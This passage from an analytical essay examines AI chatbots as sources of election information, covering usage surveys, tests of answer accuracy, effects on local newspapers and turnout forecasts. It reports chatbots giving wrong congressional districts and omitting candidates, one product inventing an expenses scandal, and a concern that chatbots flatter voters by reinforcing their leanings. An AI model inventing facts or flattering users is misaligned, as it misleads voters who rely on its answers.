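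Another survey produced a much higher figure. The National Conference on Citizenship, an American non-profit, found that 25% of adults had used AI to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14% two weeks earlier (Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026)). It warned that these levels are approximate. Timing may explain part of the gap between the surveys, since many people read up just before they vote. Pew's panel is a random sample of adults, so its figure is probably the better guide to AI use in mid-October.

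Neither figure is likely to include everyone who read an AI summary above their search results. In August 2026, 59% of American adults said they often saw these summaries, up from 45% a year earlier (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026). In a May 2026 poll of registered voters, 62% expected to use Google to learn about candidates and only 15% expected to use a chatbot (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Many voters may therefore get political information from AI without deciding to, although nobody knows how many political searches produce a summary.

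British figures are somewhat higher, but the questions differ too much for the figures to show a trend. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots to research their vote in the 2024 general election. Before the 2026 local elections, the think tank Demos found that 20% of adults had used a chatbot or AI search, according to Local Government Lawyer. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of people in Scotland had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the Scottish Parliament election that May, and 7% had used one to help decide their vote.

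Younger people use AI for election information much more often than older people. In Scotland, 25% of people aged 25 to 34 did so often or very often, while nearly 90% of those over 65 never did. This is encouraging for turnout, because young people vote less and so their turnout has more room to rise. The American poll of registered voters is less encouraging. Among people who were undecided about the congressional elections, 9% expected to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. Undecided voters were also less likely to use any of the other sources in the poll.

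Use of AI advisers could grow quickly. The share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004. The share of adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in 2026 (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). But 65% never do, and only 1% prefer chatbots to other news sources.

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 4.3 million conversations between people and chatbots from 2023 to 2025, which avoids relying on what people remember and admit in surveys. Only 3.9% touched on politics, and in most of these the user wanted something practical, such as information, a draft or help with a document. Zu defines politics broadly enough to include asking how a government benefit works or writing a complaint to an agency, so the share about how to vote must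 be smaller.

These conversations are not a representative sample. Most came from people who had agreed to let researchers publish what they typed, and some from people who had shared a conversation through a public link. Someone unsure about abortion or immigration may be less willing to discuss it when others could read the conversation.

Zu also compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election. Americans did not bring up politics much more often afterwards, but their political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme. Conversations in other countries did not change in this way. This suggests that people bring their hostility to the chatbot, but it offers little evidence on whether the chatbot adds to it.

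### What advisers tell voters

In 2026, tests of chatbots' answers about elections found error rates from zero to about a third. The lowest rate comes from *AI and Elections* (2026) by States United, an American group that works with state officials. Its researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions about registration, deadlines, voting and candidates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers, though this round covered three states instead of six.

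Many of the correct answers were incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. Arizona, which had at least nine candidates, was the hardest state. These omissions favour well-known candidates, because voters can't compare someone whose name never comes up. States United calls this a structural limitation of AI, which seems too strong. A chatbot that looks up the state's official list each time could name everyone on it, as BallotBot did when it answered from the official voter guide.

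Advisers did much worse when the answer depended on the voter's address. The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 voter guides, using addresses in every US county. The guides did not name a congressional district in 48% of cases, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one, so about 41% (0.52 × 0.78) gave the right district. Tech Times UK reports that ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot. A voter given the wrong district may compare candidates who are not on their ballot.

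Demos found the highest error rate. It tested five AI products on a single day before the Scottish election, and 34.1% of their answers contained factual errors. Some gave the wrong election date or the wrong rules on identification, and one made up an expenses scandal. One of the five products was Replika, which people use mainly for companionship, so the average may overstate the error rate most voters would encounter.

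The three tests used different products and questions, so they don't show whether chatbots got better or worse during the year. They do suggest that a chatbot is fairly safe to use for finding a state's registration deadline but unsafe for working out who is on a particular ballot. Easier access to information could help most with ballots, because those facts are hard to find elsewhere.

An adviser can also favour one party without anyone intending it. In a study of a Japanese election, researchers gave AI models profiles of left-leaning voters, and the models steered these voters to a single party because of the sources they could read. Suppose two parties have similar policies. One publishes everything on a free website, while most of what journalists have written about the other is behind paywalls. An adviser can find a dozen matches between a voter and the first party but only three for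 the second. It will recommend the first, even if its developers told it to be neutral.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports a milder case, a West Virginia voter's conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT described the sitting senator's record on immigration in some detail. It had found less from her challenger and was careful not to assume that the challenger held her party's usual positions, so the voter learned more about the senator.

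Another worry is that chatbots will flatter voters. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that they may select points that reinforce a voter's existing leanings, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". The BallotBot trial and the British trial of agreeable chatbots found little evidence of this, but their participants were researching particular questions. The West Virginia voter spent hours explaining his political values to ChatGPT, which gave it many more of his views to reinforce.

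Some users are wary of AI. In the Scottish survey, people under 35 used it the most and were also the most likely to think it biased.

### What the answers replace

How much an AI adviser improves a voter's knowledge depends on how much the voter would have learned without it. In the British trial, chatbots and web search taught people equally well, which suggests that an adviser adds almost nothing for voters who would have used a search engine. Everything it teaches is a gain for voters who would otherwise have read nothing.

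Suppose ten voters each learn three facts from an AI adviser. Without it, seven would have learned the same three from a search engine. Two would have read a long newspaper article and learned five, including two they would never have thought to ask about. One would have learned nothing. With the adviser, the last voter gains three facts and the two newspaper readers lose two each, so the group's total falls by one, even though every conversation was accurate and useful.

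There is little direct evidence on what people give up when they use AI for political information. In Scotland, 44% of those who used it this way said they did so because it was faster than other sources, and 36% because it was easier, so many of them probably had another source in mind. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) argues that fewer people now search for sources and weigh the evidence themselves. But some voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races with little news coverage, where the alternative may be to vote by party label or leave the line blank.

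People who get information by asking for it are also less likely to learn about politics by accident, a kind of learning that Prior thought cable had reduced. A chatbot normally answers what the user asked, so somebody who never asks about politics could use one every day and learn nothing about an election. AI summaries in search results appear without a request, but usually only after the person has searched for something related.

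### How advisers could starve the reporting they use

Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analyzed data from March 2025 and found that people were less likely to click on a link to another website when Google showed an AI summary. Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions that need no further reading, so the summary may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a reader who gets the answer from the summary has less reason to visit the site it came from.

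A local newspaper's website might get 40,000 visits a month from search engines, with each visit earning two cents in advertising and one visitor in a thousand subscribing at $10 a month. If half of these visitors stop clicking through to the site, the paper loses $400 a month in advertising and gains 20 fewer subscribers each month. If subscribers stay, after a year the paper will have 240 fewer than it would have had, and will be losing another $2,400 a month. The lost revenue could pay for much of a reporter's salary.

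If the paper then lets its council reporter go, AI advisers will have no council stories to summarize next year. AI companies would lose something too, but each has reason to let the others pay, because a company that funded the reporter would bear the whole cost while its rivals could also use the published stories. Downs described the same free-rider problem among voters.

Television is a worrying precedent because it reduced newspapers' local reporting more than their circulation. However, local news already got very little online traffic before AI summaries arrived, so many local papers have few search visitors to lose. The damage may be greater for papers that had built an online readership.

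Publishers can also block AI companies or charge them for access. Blocking may protect a newspaper's income, but it leaves advisers to rely on free sources, including party websites and pages written by other AI systems. The *Washington Post* found that several chatbots often cited The Ballot Brief, a site that compiles candidate profiles with AI and contains errors. It also found that ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district after citing another site that had made the same mistake.

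AI companies can very quickly change how much traffic they send to other sites. In February 2026, Google began to replace its written summaries with plain lists of links for many election questions. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, which should help the sites listed. But voters lost the explanation of which source to trust. The state's official election website was mentioned in 55.6% of the summaries and in none of the lists. When States United asked Google's AI why Google had made the change, the answer mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and revenue. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because the answer may not be based on inside information about the company's decisions.

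### The optimists and the sceptics

Optimists think voters stay ignorant because learning about politics takes time and effort, and that AI can remove this obstacle. Their strongest example is the mildly altruistic voter described earlier, who has reason to spend a minute reading up but not an hour. Advisers can also save effort that is hard to measure. Luxton and colleagues point out that people can ask a chatbot follow-up questions without worrying that a friend will judge them.

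There is some evidence that less confident people benefit. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a voting advice application built on a language model. Compared with the most confident people, those with fairly low confidence in their political abilities had about two and a half times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge. But participants judged their own gains, and someone who starts out unsure may feel they have learned more from the same few facts.

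Errors weaken the optimists' case because a careful voter has to check the answers. If the conversation takes one minute and checking takes five, the cost of the voter's time at $15 an hour rises from 25 cents to $1.50. That is more than the roughly 50 cents the ballot was worth to the mildly altruistic voter in an average state in 2008, but less than the $3 it was worth in the closest states. A voter who skips the checking risks relying on information about the wrong district.

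Sceptics reply that only people who are already interested in politics will ask AI advisers about it. Half of American adults already use chatbots and could have asked one about the 2026 election with almost no effort or expense, but about 85% of these users had not done so by mid-October, as we would expect if people lack a motive to learn.

Distrust is another possible reason. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, 63% said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. In the May poll of registered voters, only 14% thought AI gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates themselves did. Better models could reduce distrust but would not fix a lack of interest. If people who rarely follow politics use chatbots more as the answers improve, distrust was a large part of the problem.

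Current usage figures support the sceptics, but chatbots are still new to many voters, so usage may grow. Almost nobody looked for political news online in 1996, but many more people did ten years later.

### What each view predicts

The four views of cheaper information make different predictions about AI advisers, and different observations would count against them.

| View | Turnout | Knowledge gaps | Polarization | What would count against it |
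|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper information brings people to vote | Rises, most in local races and among people who knew little | Narrow | No clear prediction | Users learn more, but official records show that they vote no more often |
| Cheaper media draws many people away from politics | Rises among people who like news and falls among the rest | Widen | Voters become more partisan as moderates drop out | People with little interest in politics learn as much as everyone else once advisers are common |
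| Cheaper information polarizes voters | No clear prediction | Both sides know more, but about different things | Rises | After a year or more, people given an adviser are no more extreme or hostile than people without one |
| Voters lack a motive to learn | Hardly changes | Hardly change, or widen slightly because interested people ask more | Hardly changes | Uninterested people start asking unprompted and remember the answers |

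If the first view is right, AI advisers should raise participation most in obscure elections. Nearly everyone has heard of the presidential candidates, so an adviser can add little there. In a race for county judge, it could give people who would otherwise guess a reason to choose one candidate. If neither turnout nor the share of completed ballots rises even in these races, the first view will be hard to defend.

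The second view depends on what else AI offers. The technology that answers questions about the ballot can also provide stories, games and companionship. If these uses take time from news, or if people ask chatbots questions instead of visiting news sites, some people will encounter less politics than before. As with cable television, average turnout may not reveal this.

Testing the third view requires studying neutral advisers as well as agreeable ones, because in Vaeth's model even a neutral adviser can polarize its users. Most chatbot experiments have lasted minutes or weeks, which is too short to rule out polarization by either kind.

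The fourth view is the cheapest to test. Surveying the same people before several elections about their interest in politics and their use of advisers would show whether uninterested people ever start asking advisers about politics. Companies could also find out from their own records, which are much larger than the public collections Zu used.

### A worked forecast

A rough estimate of the effect on turnout requires the share of voters who use an adviser, the share of those users who would otherwise have learned nothing, and the effect on each of those people.

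For the first, Pew's 8% is a reasonable low figure and the National Conference on Citizenship's 25% is a reasonable high one, if adults in general are similar to eligible voters. No survey measures the second, so the low and high figures of 10% and 40% are guesses. For the third, the low case uses 0.8 percentage points, the average effect of a canvasser's visit in Europe. The high case uses four points, the estimated effect of reading a newspaper in the decades before 1928. The calculation assumes that AI advisers don't affect whether anyone else votes.

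| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible voters who use an adviser | 8% | 25% |
| Share of users who would otherwise have learned nothing | 10% | 40% |
| Rise in turnout among those users | 0.8 points | 4 points |
| Extra voters per 100,000 eligible | 6 | 400 |
| Rise in overall turnout | 0.006 points | 0.4 points |

Even the high case is only as large as the effect of the 2010 Facebook message. It would be too small to detect in national turnout figures, which move by several points between elections for other reasons. The true effect could also be zero, since none of the trials has yet shown that a chatbot raises recorded turnout.

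The same method gives a small effect on knowledge. In Sevi's trial, a chatbot raised young people's knowledge scores by 13 points on the issues they cared about most. In the high case, the average voter's score on such issues would rise by 1.3 points (0.25 × 0.4 × 13). The low case is again zero, because BallotBot's users knew no more than other people a week later.

The first two inputs probably move together. Early users tend to be people who would have looked things up anyway, so at 25% use, the share of users who would otherwise be uninformed may be below 40%. If advisers spread to 60% of voters, roughly the share of adults who already see AI summaries often, later users might be less interested in politics. At that level of use, with the other high figures unchanged, turnout would rise by almost one percentage point (0.6 × 0.4 × 4).

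Extra voters affect who wins only if they lean one way. If the 400 new voters in the high case split 60 to 40, the margin changes by 80 votes. The accuracy and balance of the advisers' answers may affect election results more than turnout does. If all 25,000 users in the high case vote, and slanted answers cause one in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other, 250 people switch and the margin changes by 500 votes.

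Damage to newspapers could also outweigh the gain in turnout. Between 1869 and 1928, a county's first newspaper raised turnout by about one point. If losing a county's only paper now lowers turnout in congressional elections by one point, adviser-driven closures affecting 40% of voters would cancel the high-case gain of 0.4 points. Closures affecting less than 1% of voters would cancel the low-case gain. The one-point estimate is old and may be too high for readers who have other sources. Still, a trial that gives people a chatbot while their newspaper stays open can't measure the overall effect on turnout.

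### A trial in Benin

The most useful trial now under way is in Benin. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke et al., 2026) describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 university students around the April 2026 presidential election and divide them into three equal groups. One group gets encouragement to use a general chatbot on WhatsApp, another gets the same chatbot and a fact-checking one, and the third gets neither. The researchers pay for access and will measure knowledge, attitudes, turnout and choice of candidate. The trial is due to end in June 2027.

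Only 32% of people in Benin have internet access, and mobile data is expensive across the region, so more users may have had no good alternative. That would raise the second input in the forecast. But the participants are university students, who are probably better informed than most voters there.

The trial also uses paid quizzes to encourage students to use the chatbots. If the students learn more, it may be hard to tell whether they did so because answers were easier to get or because the quizzes gave them a reason to ask. A fourth group with free access and no quizzes would have separated the two effects, as a similar group did in the experiment on uncensored internet access in China.

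The study is also too small to detect the effects on turnout in the forecast above. If about half the students vote, comparing two groups of 1,000 can reliably detect only differences in turnout of about six percentage points or more. The high forecast assumes an effect of four points for each newly informed user, so finding no clear effect on turnout would be compatible with both the low and the high forecast. The results on knowledge should be more informative, because quiz scores can show smaller changes than a record of whether each student voted.
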